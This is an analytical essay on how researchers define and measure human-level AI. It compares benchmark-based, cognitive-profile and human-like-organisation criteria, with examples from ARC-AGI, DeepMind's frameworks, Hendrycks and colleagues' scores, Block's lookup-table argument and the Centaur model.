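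ARC Prize announced this plan almost six months before Astra's result, so it did not invent the plan to avoid admitting that a machine had passed. Its changes to the scoring and its decision to publish the adapter results also helped AI. The definition has stayed the same, and each version of the benchmark samples a different part of it.

The complaint is more serious for anyone trying to forecast a date. Each version has a clear target, but ARC Prize does not regard reaching it as AGI. No fixed test marks the end of the series, which depends partly on how good the designers are at thinking of new games. If they run out of ideas, AGI will seem to have arrived before it actually has.

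It is better to check whether ordinary people can still do the tasks in future versions. Until now, ARC Prize has kept only tasks that at least two untrained people could solve. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own abilities and then uses them to improve further. Most people have never made an important invention or redesigned their own minds. The complaint will be fair if a future version includes tasks that no ordinary tester can do, because that would change which humans AI must match.

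## Scoring separate mental abilities against people

Human minds do more than learn new things, so several research groups define human-level AI with a cognitive profile. This is a set of separate scores for abilities such as reasoning, memory and perception, which are compared with human scores. The groups take these abilities from human psychology, but they score what a system does, regardless of how it works internally.

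### Grading performance and generality separately

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, which rates AI systems on two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that level. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and a "Virtuoso" system, one level above "Expert", reaches the 99th percentile. At each level, a system is either narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of September 2023 as general, but only at "Emerging", the lowest level for AI.

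The percentiles are based only on people who have the relevant skill, so the standard is higher than it sounds. If 4% of adults can program, a system that matches the median programmer outperforms about 98% of all adults.

The levels also show how far apart other definitions are. Morris and colleagues match the definition in OpenAI's charter to "Virtuoso AGI". They match the older definition popularised by Shane Legg, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, to "Competent AGI", two levels lower.

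The framework is much less precise about generality. A general rating requires the stated performance on "most" cognitive tasks, but the team expects the eventual pass mark to be very high, though probably not 100%. A system that matched skilled adults on 60% of tasks would satisfy "most" but miss such a pass mark. The team did not decide which tasks to include or whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. It also did not build a benchmark, so the framework alone is not enough to determine whether the models of 2026 are "Competent".

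Later authors have tried to measure generality more finely. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) replaced the choice between narrow and general with five levels, which depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are, as *Defining AI Agents* explains. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) instead sorts tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and scores a system by its worst result in each family. To reach a level, the system must pass a threshold in every family. This scoring method prevents a good average from hiding a failure, but a single badly designed test could keep a system at a lower level.

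### Ten areas of ability

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI with a well-educated adult on a specific list of abilities. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human abilities are related.

Psychologists developed the theory by giving many different tests to large groups of people. If people who remember digits well also tend to remember words well, a statistical method called factor analysis groups the two tests under one ability. The theory has three layers. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning, and the middle layer contains broad abilities, such as visual processing. The top layer is *g*, a general factor that reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others.

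A 2009 version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew lists 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and physical coordination, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, left out physical abilities and arranged the rest into ten areas worth 10 percentage points each.

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
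| General knowledge | Explain the aims of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
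| Retrieving long-term memories | List many uses of a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Choose the flat shape that folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's scores also varied within areas. It got full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm or musical judgment. In retrieval, it scored zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. One example task is a question about Napoleon's South African campaign. To answer well, a model must say that there was no such campaign.

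Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Storage, retrieval and speed did not improve. A straight line through the two total scores, from models released about two and a half years apart, reaches 100% in about 2029. If each of the ten areas is projected separately, the total never reaches 100%, because those three areas stay flat. Neither projection is very reliable with only two models, but the total makes progress look more even across the areas than it was.

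A score of 100% is also a harder standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents someone who has mastered every tested area, rather than someone with a college degree. Many graduates would presumably lose points on calculus or keeping a beat. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises the definition for specifying precisely which people it uses as the standard. That praise seems too generous without a measured score for those people. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing attempts to measure progress towards AGI for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

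Official scores for newer models are hard to find. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the original figures in November. Later results on ARC-AGI suggest that models have closed much of the gap in on-the-spot reasoning, but full marks for that ability would raise GPT-5's total only from 57% to 60%. Most of GPT-5's missing points are for memory, vision, hearing and speed.

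### Turning ten scores into one

The 57% is an arithmetic mean, so a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% with full marks in nine areas and none in the tenth. If the missing area were memory storage, they write, the system would have a form of amnesia that severely limited it. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts, yet they add up the scores as if the areas were independent.

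The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, so its geometric mean is 0%, whatever its other nine scores are.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a middle way. If *s*<sub>i</sub> is the score in area *i* as a fraction of full marks, a whole family of averages has the form:

M<sub>p</sub> = (average of *s*<sub>i</sub><sup>p</sup>)<sup>1/p</sup>

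At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati's coherence measure averages M<sub>p</sub> over all values of p from −1 to 1. The published results use slightly earlier area scores, which total 58% for GPT-5.

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence measure |
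|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% rather than 0% because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth. The result depends heavily on the replacement value, since one thousandth would have given 31% and one billionth 8%. The coherence measure is less sensitive to the zero, which lowers it only to about 22% when left unchanged.

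Fourati's coherence measure is still extremely sensitive to small changes in scores near zero. It gives GPT-5 23%, based on the same area scores that total 57%. If GPT-5 gained one point for storing memories, its arithmetic mean would rise to 58%, but its coherence measure would rise to 48%. A forecaster who plotted that measure over time might mistake a modest new memory feature for a major advance.

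How the abilities are divided matters as much. McGrew's 2009 list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If GPT-5's scores of 0 and 4 for these were averaged into a single area with a score of 2 out of 10, its geometric mean and its coherence measure would both be about 54%, with no change to the model. Separating the two makes sense for language models, which can recall facts from their training without being able to store anything new, but the example shows how much a strict average depends on the list of abilities.

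Fourati also argues that the coherence measure agrees better with difficult reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10–18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's coherence score of 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's coherence score of 7% is close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak support because the percentages measure different things, and specialised contest entries have since passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 without becoming generally capable.

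Penalising imbalance makes more sense for some jobs than for others. An assistant that forgets a project overnight is a poor replacement for an employee, even if it writes perfectly, but a translator can do the job without a sense of rhythm. No single formula can reflect both cases. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their total score could mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile with it. All these averages give 100% to a system with full marks everywhere, so the dispute is only about how far away the milestone is.

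### DeepMind's percentile profiles

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework avoids the problem by reporting ten results and no total. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

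They add problem solving and social cognition, which combine the others.

For each faculty, testers would compare the system with the representative sample of adults described earlier and report its percentile. The team thinks a system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work. The tests should be private and checked by an independent third party. They should also vary in format and difficulty so that no single quirk of presentation determines the result.

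Testers would still have to combine many tasks into one score for each faculty. They could average the results, or use a statistical model that accounts for how hard each question is. Percentiles can exaggerate small differences. If nearly everybody in the sample gets 95–100% on an easy attention test, a system that gets 94% could rank near the bottom.

Both lists draw on research into human cognition, but they differ in several ways. The older list, by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives speed a tenth of the total score. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They treat metacognition and social cognition as whole faculties, whereas the older list gives reasoning about other people's beliefs 2% of the total. They also test how well a system keeps track of information over time, by whatever means, without separating short-term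 from long-term memory, which they regard as mechanisms of the human brain that an AI may not share.

This affects how one judges a common workaround for a lack of lasting memory. A model can appear to remember last week's work if somebody feeds it a very long record of that work or lets it search saved notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and doubt that they can substitute for lasting memory, partly because long records take a lot of computing to process and fail on tasks that accumulate context over weeks. Burnell and colleagues would test the system with its built-in tools. If the workaround does fail over several weeks, a memory test of that length would expose the failure without anyone having to inspect the system's design.

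The framework's paper contains profiles of three hypothetical systems but no real ones. Burnell and colleagues said that tests were scarcest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In March 2026 they announced a $200,000 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to create tests for these abilities.

One of the winners for executive functions was Turn Bench, a set of simple games that zxsimon describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, a player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so the player may have to abandon a plan. In one game, the model Claude Haiku described starting a farm as "a critical mistake" but kept building to finish what it had started. In the battle games, a player has to discover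 which creatures beat which others, and the pattern may then reverse. Five human testers found these games easy, while some leading models did badly.

This is good evidence that some models were bad at changing plans in settings that people handle easily. But five testers are far too few to give a percentile, and the contest asked for individual tests, not a complete profile of any system. The framework's plan for measurement is therefore more developed than its results.

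### Are human abilities the right units for machines?

Factor analysis finds abilities by looking at how people differ, so it would miss an ability that every healthy person had to the same degree, however essential it was. This is a problem for anyone who applies the results to machines, because a machine might lack that ability.

Psychologists and AI researchers also mean different things by "general". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the AI debate has largely ignored the long research tradition that already defines general intelligence. In that tradition, *g* summarises the correlations between people's scores on different tests. Somebody with a low *g* can still talk, plan a day, recognise faces and learn a card game, which makes them very general by the standards of the AI debate.

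GPT-5's scores show that the human groupings fit it poorly. In working memory it earned 2 of 2 points for text, 0 of 2 for sound and 1 of 4 for images. A person's score on a test of remembering digits is useful evidence about their working memory more broadly, but GPT-5's would have been badly misleading. GPT-5 also scored 9 out of 10 for knowledge and 0 for storing new memories. That combination is very unusual in people, who build up their knowledge by remembering things, and would suggest a brain injury.

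Researchers could apply factor analysis to AI models instead. A 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac covered 591 models and 12 tests and found that the models' abilities were related, as people's are. But Hendrycks and colleagues cite the study as evidence that many abilities rise with training compute. A shared factor among models may therefore reflect how much computation developers used to train them, which has no obvious human equivalent. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) calls the 591 models only "nominally distinct", so some may not be independent cases despite their different names. It adds that factor analysis identifies associations between scores but does not reveal a mechanism inside the system.

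These findings also weaken one of Fourati's arguments for strict averages, which is that human abilities depend on one another, so that a person with a poor working memory tends to reason less well. GPT-5's profile suggests that a machine's abilities can be much more uneven than a person's. The comparison with engineered systems, which fail at their weakest component, is a better argument, but it requires knowing which components a given job uses.

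The categories can still serve as a checklist. If testers examine every narrow ability directly, they need not assume that success at one implies success at another, and a system that passes every test has shown that it has all the listed abilities. The groupings then affect only the weights, which make no difference to a score of 100% but matter a great deal for intermediate scores. The groupings also matter a great deal for any test that uses a few tasks to represent a whole faculty.

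Burnell and colleagues concede much of the objection. They think it likely that some parts of human cognition are irrelevant to AI, and that AI systems have processes people lack. They call their list a practical starting point and expect to revise it. They use human faculties because, they argue, a system far behind people in any of them cannot match the generality of human intelligence. This argument does not require the faculties to exist as separate parts inside the machine.

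### Practised answers and misleading tests

Psychologists design their tests for people who have not already seen the questions. A language model's training data may include published tests and their answers, or similar questions. ARC Prize believes leading models have been trained on questions similar to its puzzles.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions and trying similar new ones. They also define each ability by a task description rather than a fixed set of questions. Passing an existing dataset is usually necessary but never sufficient, and testers can switch to better tests as these appear. But graders have to use their judgment, and the definition explicitly allows them to reach different scores. Burnell and colleagues' private tests would be harder to practise for and easier to score consistently, but outsiders would have to trust whoever kept them.

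Even a question a model has never seen can fail to measure the ability it is meant to test. Morris and colleagues raised this problem, known as construct validity, in 2023, when they warned that many tests designed for people might not be valid for machines. The number of possible answers can change a comparison. *CogBattery* (2026), which compares language models with people on cognitive tasks, cites a study of Japanese general knowledge in which GPT-4's confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than people's did when there were four possible answers, but not when there were two. A tester who used only one format would have reached the wrong conclusion about the ability in general.

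Consistent scores are not enough to show validity either, because a test can be reliable and still rank AI systems in the wrong order. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* describes a study that ranked language models by their answers to psychological questionnaires and then by their behaviour on matching tasks. The questionnaire scores were fairly stable, but the two rankings disagreed, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. Attitude questionnaires are easier to answer insincerely than memory tests, so the result may not carry over to tests of ability.

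zxsimon points out that a model's score depends on both its ability and how well the prompt draws that ability out, and suggests testing with a range of prompts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. An employee is expected to notice unprompted that a plan has stopped working, whereas a model can usually tell from a test question that there is something to notice.

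Decades of research connect people's test scores with their performance at work. Little comparable research exists for language models, as zxsimon notes. Burnell and colleagues say that studies still need to establish what a weakness in each faculty means in practice, and they recommend testing a system on the actual work before anyone relies on it. A cognitive profile could then help explain why the system failed, but an employer could not yet use it to predict which jobs the system can do.

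## The case for and against requiring human-like organisation

A cognitive profile does not describe how a system works internally. Under a stricter criterion, a system is human-level only if its internal components and processes resemble those of human cognition. A machine that outscored people on every test would not qualify if it reached its answers through different processes. Critics who deny that language models are intelligent often rely on some version of this criterion, even when they accept that the models' answers are good.

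### How close the resemblance has to be

The neuroscientist David Marr, in a 1982 book on vision, distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. Adding up a shopping bill illustrates them:

- **What the system computes.** A person and a till both compute the sum of the prices.
- **What procedure it follows.** The person adds decimal digits from right to left and carries. The till's chip adds binary numbers.
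- **What physical form it takes.** The person uses neurons, and the till uses transistors.

Requiring a system to compute the same thing as a human adds little to a performance test. In addition, for example, any system that always gives the right total is already computing the right sum. Requiring the same physical form would exclude every digital computer. The criterion is therefore most interesting when it requires a system to use the same procedure as a human.

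Even then, the requirement for human-like organisation can be more or less strict. Laird, Wray and colleagues, in *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, describe researchers who build computer models to explain human thinking, and who check that a model takes as long and makes errors as often as people do. By that standard, a program that multiplied slowly and sometimes forgot to carry would be a better model of a person, even though it would be less useful as a calculator. Laird and colleagues do not require human-level AI to match human timing and errors. They want it to have the full range of human abilities, and treat inspiration from people as "a tactic instead of a necessity".

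The philosopher Ned Block gives an example of why requiring a strict match seems unfair in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block imagines that we meet Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, and that psychologists then discover their minds use quite different procedures from ours. For instance, one species might reason directly with sentences of ordinary language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent.

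### What a human-like mind would contain

Anyone who requires AI to be organised like a human mind needs an account of how human minds are organised. In 1990 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell called for unified theories of cognition, which would explain all cognitive behaviour with a "single set of mechanisms" (quoted in *Anatomy of a Task*). The same mechanisms would account for remembering a phone number and solving a puzzle, for example.

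A cognitive architecture is a theory of this kind in the form of a program. Its memories and basic processes stay the same for every task, and only the knowledge in them changes. Soar, which Newell helped to create, has a working memory for its current situation and separate long-term memories for skills, facts and past events. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) notes that Soar shares many features with two other architectures, ACT-R and Sigma. In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom turned these shared features into a Standard Model of the Mind, now usually called the Common Model of Cognition.

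The Standard Model has components for perception and movement, a working memory, a declarative memory for facts and a procedural memory for skills. It runs in cycles of about 50 milliseconds, and each cycle selects one deliberate step. Suppose somebody asks you for the capital of France:

1. Perception puts the question into working memory.
2. Procedural memory compares its rules with the contents of working memory, and a rule for answering factual questions matches.
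3. The rule places a request for the missing fact in working memory.
4. Declarative memory finds "Paris" and puts it into working memory, ready for a later cycle.

In that later cycle, another rule matches and triggers the movement component to say the word. The model has no separate component for planning, so longer thinking takes more cycles. Ten minutes of thought would need about 12,000. The long-term memories also change a little as the system uses them, so it learns while it works.

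The Standard Model of the Mind is deliberately incomplete. On USC's *2017 Symposium* page, the model's creators explain that they often left things out because researchers had not agreed about them, not because they were unimportant. Critics doubted that the agreement went very deep. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) pointed out that the standard model of particle physics has symmetry laws that make it predictive, while a model of the mind has neither such laws nor an agreed level of detail. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord complained of a "glaring omission" and questioned the standard of evidence. Soar and Sigma share a creator, Rosenbloom, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent projects would be. If the Standard Model defined human-level AI, a revision in psychology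 could change the milestone even if the machines stayed the same.

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adapts a list of twelve requirements for an architecture. Some concern its internal workings, such as using symbols and holding beliefs that do not depend on what it currently perceives. Others concern behaviour that a tester can observe, such as taking on new tasks without reprogramming.

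Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, start from child development instead. They propose five main ingredients:

- **Intuitive physics:** by about two months, infants expect objects to persist and not to pass through each other.
- **Intuitive psychology:** infants expect other people to have goals and to pursue them efficiently.
- **Causal models:** people explain what produced their observations, as well as predicting what comes next.
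- **Compositionality:** people build new ideas from familiar parts, as they might see an unfamiliar letter as a combination of pen strokes.
- **Learning to learn:** people use what they learned from earlier tasks to learn new ones faster.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a six-module architecture that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed that year. In a car approaching a junction, for example, the perception module estimates where the other cars are, and the actor proposes sequences of actions, such as braking or continuing. The world model predicts the result of each sequence, and the cost module estimates how bad that result would be. A short-term memory keeps track of the predictions, while a configurator prepares the other modules for the task. The actor carries out the first action of the best sequence, and the process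 repeats. LeCun thought the world model was the hardest part to build.

A system could easily satisfy one of these proposals and fail another. The Standard Model stores skills as rules that operate on symbols, whereas LeCun's modules learn by gradual numerical adjustment. Lake and colleagues specify kinds of knowledge and learning but not a fixed set of components.

### A machine that looks up every reply

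Block's best-known argument is that behaving intelligently is not enough to make a machine intelligent. Block was arguing against the view, associated with the Turing test, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone says.

Suppose programmers give a machine a list of every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine would converse sensibly for an hour, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to somebody who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against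 the other.

Such a list would be absurdly large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a conversation of 1,000 words, the number of possible sequences is:

50,000<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 10<sup>4,699</sup>

Even if the machine left out gibberish, it would have to store far more conversations than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10<sup>80</sup>). Block supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences, which gives 10<sup>1,500</sup> conversations of 100 sentences. If the machine stored just one reply to each thing the judge might say, and the judge spoke 50 times, there would still be 10<sup>750</sup> conversations.

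The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, 2015) calculated that such a machine could last no more than a few seconds if it had to fit into the physical universe. A rough calculation gives a similar order of magnitude. If English carries about one bit per letter, someone speaking 200 five-letter words a minute produces about 17 bits a second. After 16 seconds, the number of things they could have said is about 10<sup>80</sup>, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

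Block replies that the machine in his argument only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to reply sensibly, even an imaginary machine that has this capacity but isn't intelligent refutes the definition. Block also points out that adding a requirement that an intelligent system not need exponentially growing resources would already place a condition on its internal processing.

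A lookup table that stored a reply for every possible conversation could pass a conversation test without being intelligent. This is a good objection to defining intelligence as passing the test, but a weak one to using the test as evidence of intelligence. Shieber (2006) argues that passing can give statistical, if not logical, proof of intelligence, and that the difference has no practical importance. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson similarly emphasises that the table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so a language model that fits in a data centre cannot be such a table.

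The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, objects that size no longer matters. He cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Some philosophers and computer scientists also question Block's conclusion about the table. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in its processes. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, imagines an automatic procedure that converts a program modelling a human mind into a table of the program's replies to every possible conversation. No programmer would have thought of the replies, and the table would be an optimised version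 of the original program. McDermott argues that anyone who accepts the original as intelligent cannot simply dismiss the table.

Block's argument, even if correct, excludes only one kind of processing. He explicitly allows that intelligence could come from processing very different from ours, as in his Martian example, so the argument does not support requiring human-like organisation.

### Why a forecaster might care about organisation

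Every test covers only a small part of what a system may have to do. Knowing how the system works could help predict how it will perform on the rest.

Lake and colleagues illustrate this with DQN, a 2015 program that learned 49 Atari video games and matched or beat people at 29 of them. It did badly at Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After the equivalent of 924 hours of practice, DQN scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer scored after about two hours. Improved versions reached 96% of the gamer's score. But Lake and colleagues expected such programs to need more training if somebody changed the colours of the objects or set a new goal, such as catching as many fish as possible, whereas a person who understands the game can switch goals immediately.

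People rely on their shared cognitive organisation when they judge each other's intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that we should judge machines as we judge people, by what they do, since we never look inside other people's heads. Maudlin answers that knowing a speaker has a human brain is itself evidence about how they produced their words, so the same words from a machine justify a weaker conclusion. He seems right, but this is a reason to test machines more widely than people, and enough varied testing could make up for the missing evidence.

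Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. A doctor's knowledge of which human abilities fail together would therefore be a poor guide to how a language model fails.

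The usual argument against the criterion is an analogy with flight. In a textbook that Lake and colleagues quote, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig observe that artificial flight succeeded when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and began to study aerodynamics. Similarly, a useful drug helps patients just as much whether or not the AI system that designed it reasons like a chemist.

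Many researchers who study human cognition accept that AI need not imitate it. Lake and colleagues call it "perfectly reasonable" to develop AI without imitating people, and Laird and colleagues report that many builders of human-level systems think an exact copy of the human mind is unnecessary. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues go further, holding that many qualities of human cognition are not essential to general intelligence.

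A weakness of the analogy is that aerodynamics lets engineers predict how a new wing will behave before anyone flies it, while AI researchers have no comparably good theory of how a new model will behave in untested situations. Resemblance to people is a crude substitute for such a theory, but a forecaster who ignores it has to rely even more on broad testing.

### Predictions about missing components

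If organisation predicts performance, systems that lack an important component should fail where advocates of that component expect. Results from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough check of this prediction.

In July 2022, Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird wrote that programs which produce fluent text are specialised systems for "narrowly defined tasks" and need massive amounts of training. They were right about the training, but the claim of narrowness has not held up well. Language models have since completed many of the varied projects in the Remote Labor Index and helped prove a new theorem about prime numbers, without the separate memories for facts and skills that the Standard Model describes.

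It is less clear whether Lake and colleagues' ingredients are necessary. The games in ARC-AGI-3 test something similar to Frostbite. In the spring of 2026, leading models could not figure out how the games worked, much as one would expect of systems that cannot build causal models. By September, GPT-6 Astra usually played them at least as efficiently as people.

Quick learning may not require these ingredients, or Astra may have acquired them during training. Lake and colleagues allowed for the second possibility. They did not insist that engineers build the ingredients in, and they thought future neural networks might learn some of them. When a reviewer objected that DQN had started from scratch while people bring years of experience to a new game, they agreed and called this prior knowledge the secret of people's success. Astra also brought a great deal of prior knowledge to its games.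 But if every failure is taken to show that an ingredient is missing, and every success that the system has learned it, then only evidence about what happens inside the model, and not test scores, could refute the claim that quick learning requires the ingredients.

Memory gives the organisational view better support. Both the Standard Model and the requirements that Adams and colleagues list include learning while the system operates. GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories fits this view almost by definition, so it matters more whether poor memory harms other abilities. Poor memory clearly can, since Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness discarded its earlier reasoning.

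However, the component that made the difference was ordinary software outside the model and bore little resemblance to human memory. This result supports a functional version of the criterion, in which a system needs something that performs the function of each important component, whatever its form. A tester could check for each function with tasks that depend on it.

Whether language models have world models depends on whether the term is defined by function or by form. LeCun's design calls for a separate module that simulates the results of possible actions and guides planning. In 2022 Meta AI suggested that training such models might be the main obstacle to real progress in AI over the following decades. AI has progressed very quickly since then, largely through language models that do not follow LeCun's design. Chen and colleagues would say that these have world models anyway, because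 in their view a world model needs only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A system that can predict what happens to a glass dropped on stone has a little of this ability.

Current agents are still weak at some spatial work, such as using 3D design software, which is roughly where one would expect trouble if LeCun is right. But a shortage of suitable training data could also explain this weakness, so it is not strong evidence that agents need his architecture.

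### Consciousness is a separate question

Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now talk about AGI are really asking about superintelligence, or about whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. Consciousness here means having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. Block's argument is about intelligence in the sense of thought or reason, and the Standard Model is about memories and processing steps, so neither requires a machine to have experiences.

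A computer running Soar would have much of the organisation that the Standard Model describes, but this would not settle whether it had experiences. Block's Martians might feel pain even though their minds work very differently from ours. Some theories tie consciousness to a particular way of organising information, so evidence about a system's internal workings could help determine both whether it counts as human-level AI and whether it is conscious. But someone who accepts such a theory could still define human-level AI by performance alone, and would then have to ask separately whether the system was conscious.

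## Testing whether a system works like a human mind

A requirement for human-like organisation is useful only if researchers can check whether a system meets it. They can compare the system's mistakes and response times with people's, compare its internal activity with brain recordings, or trace the steps it takes to reach an answer. They could also try to copy a human brain, which would guarantee a close resemblance if it worked.

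### Mistakes, biases and response times

Mistakes are better evidence than correct answers of whether a machine uses the same procedure as a person. A child who forgets to carry will write 36 + 59 = 85, and a machine that also writes 85 may be adding in the same way. If both answer every question correctly, it is hard to tell from their answers whether they use the same procedure.

Binz, Akata and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), applied this idea to 160 psychology experiments, covering about 60,000 people and 10.7 million choices. In one experiment, participants repeatedly picked one of two slot machines and saw how many points it gave. The team rewrote the experiments as text and used them to train Centaur, a version of the freely available language model Llama 3.1 70B, to predict what each participant would do next, whether or not it was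 sensible.

The team held back data from a tenth of the participants and tested how well Centaur predicted those people's choices. The score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual choice. Centaur scored 0.44 and the original Llama 0.58, which correspond to typical probabilities of 64% and 56%. The team also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. One changed the story of a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, one offered three options in a task that Centaur had seen with two, and one used logic problems from a law school entrance test.

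| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems | 19% | 15% | none available |

The specialised models are theories that psychologists wrote for particular kinds of experiment. Centaur beat them on new participants in all but one experiment. Its uncertainty about each choice also helped to predict how long people took, since people tend to be slower when their choice is harder to predict. Binz and colleagues found that this uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in nearly four million response times, compared with 77% for the specialised models.

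Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person, because the model is given all the person's earlier choices. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) give the example of two slot machines that swap their odds halfway through a game. A program that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice will be right most of the time, but if it plays by itself, it will pick the same machine forever. When the team let Centaur play this game by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched machines.

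The evidence on this point is mixed. In a different slot-machine game, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing by itself, earned about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and explored unfamiliar options about as much. Namazova and colleagues tested the same game and found that, unlike people, Centaur did not explore more when it had more rounds left. Different patterns of choice can produce similar totals, but the two teams still seem to disagree about exploration. In the game with swapped odds, Centaur was compared with simulated learners, not real people.

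Centaur may also rely less on the task than its scores suggest. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four experiments with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models in all four, though less well than with the real instructions. The test is odd because Centaur was trained to predict participants, not to follow instructions. But *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* provides similar evidence. It found that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in people's sequences of choices, and that Centaur did worse than specialised models on some tasks without access to earlier choices.

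People do have such habits, so a good model should capture them, but a model could do so and still miss the reasoning that an experiment was designed to study. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) follows the same people through several tasks and uses their behaviour in one to predict their behaviour in another. Habits specific to a single task would help less with predicting behaviour across tasks.

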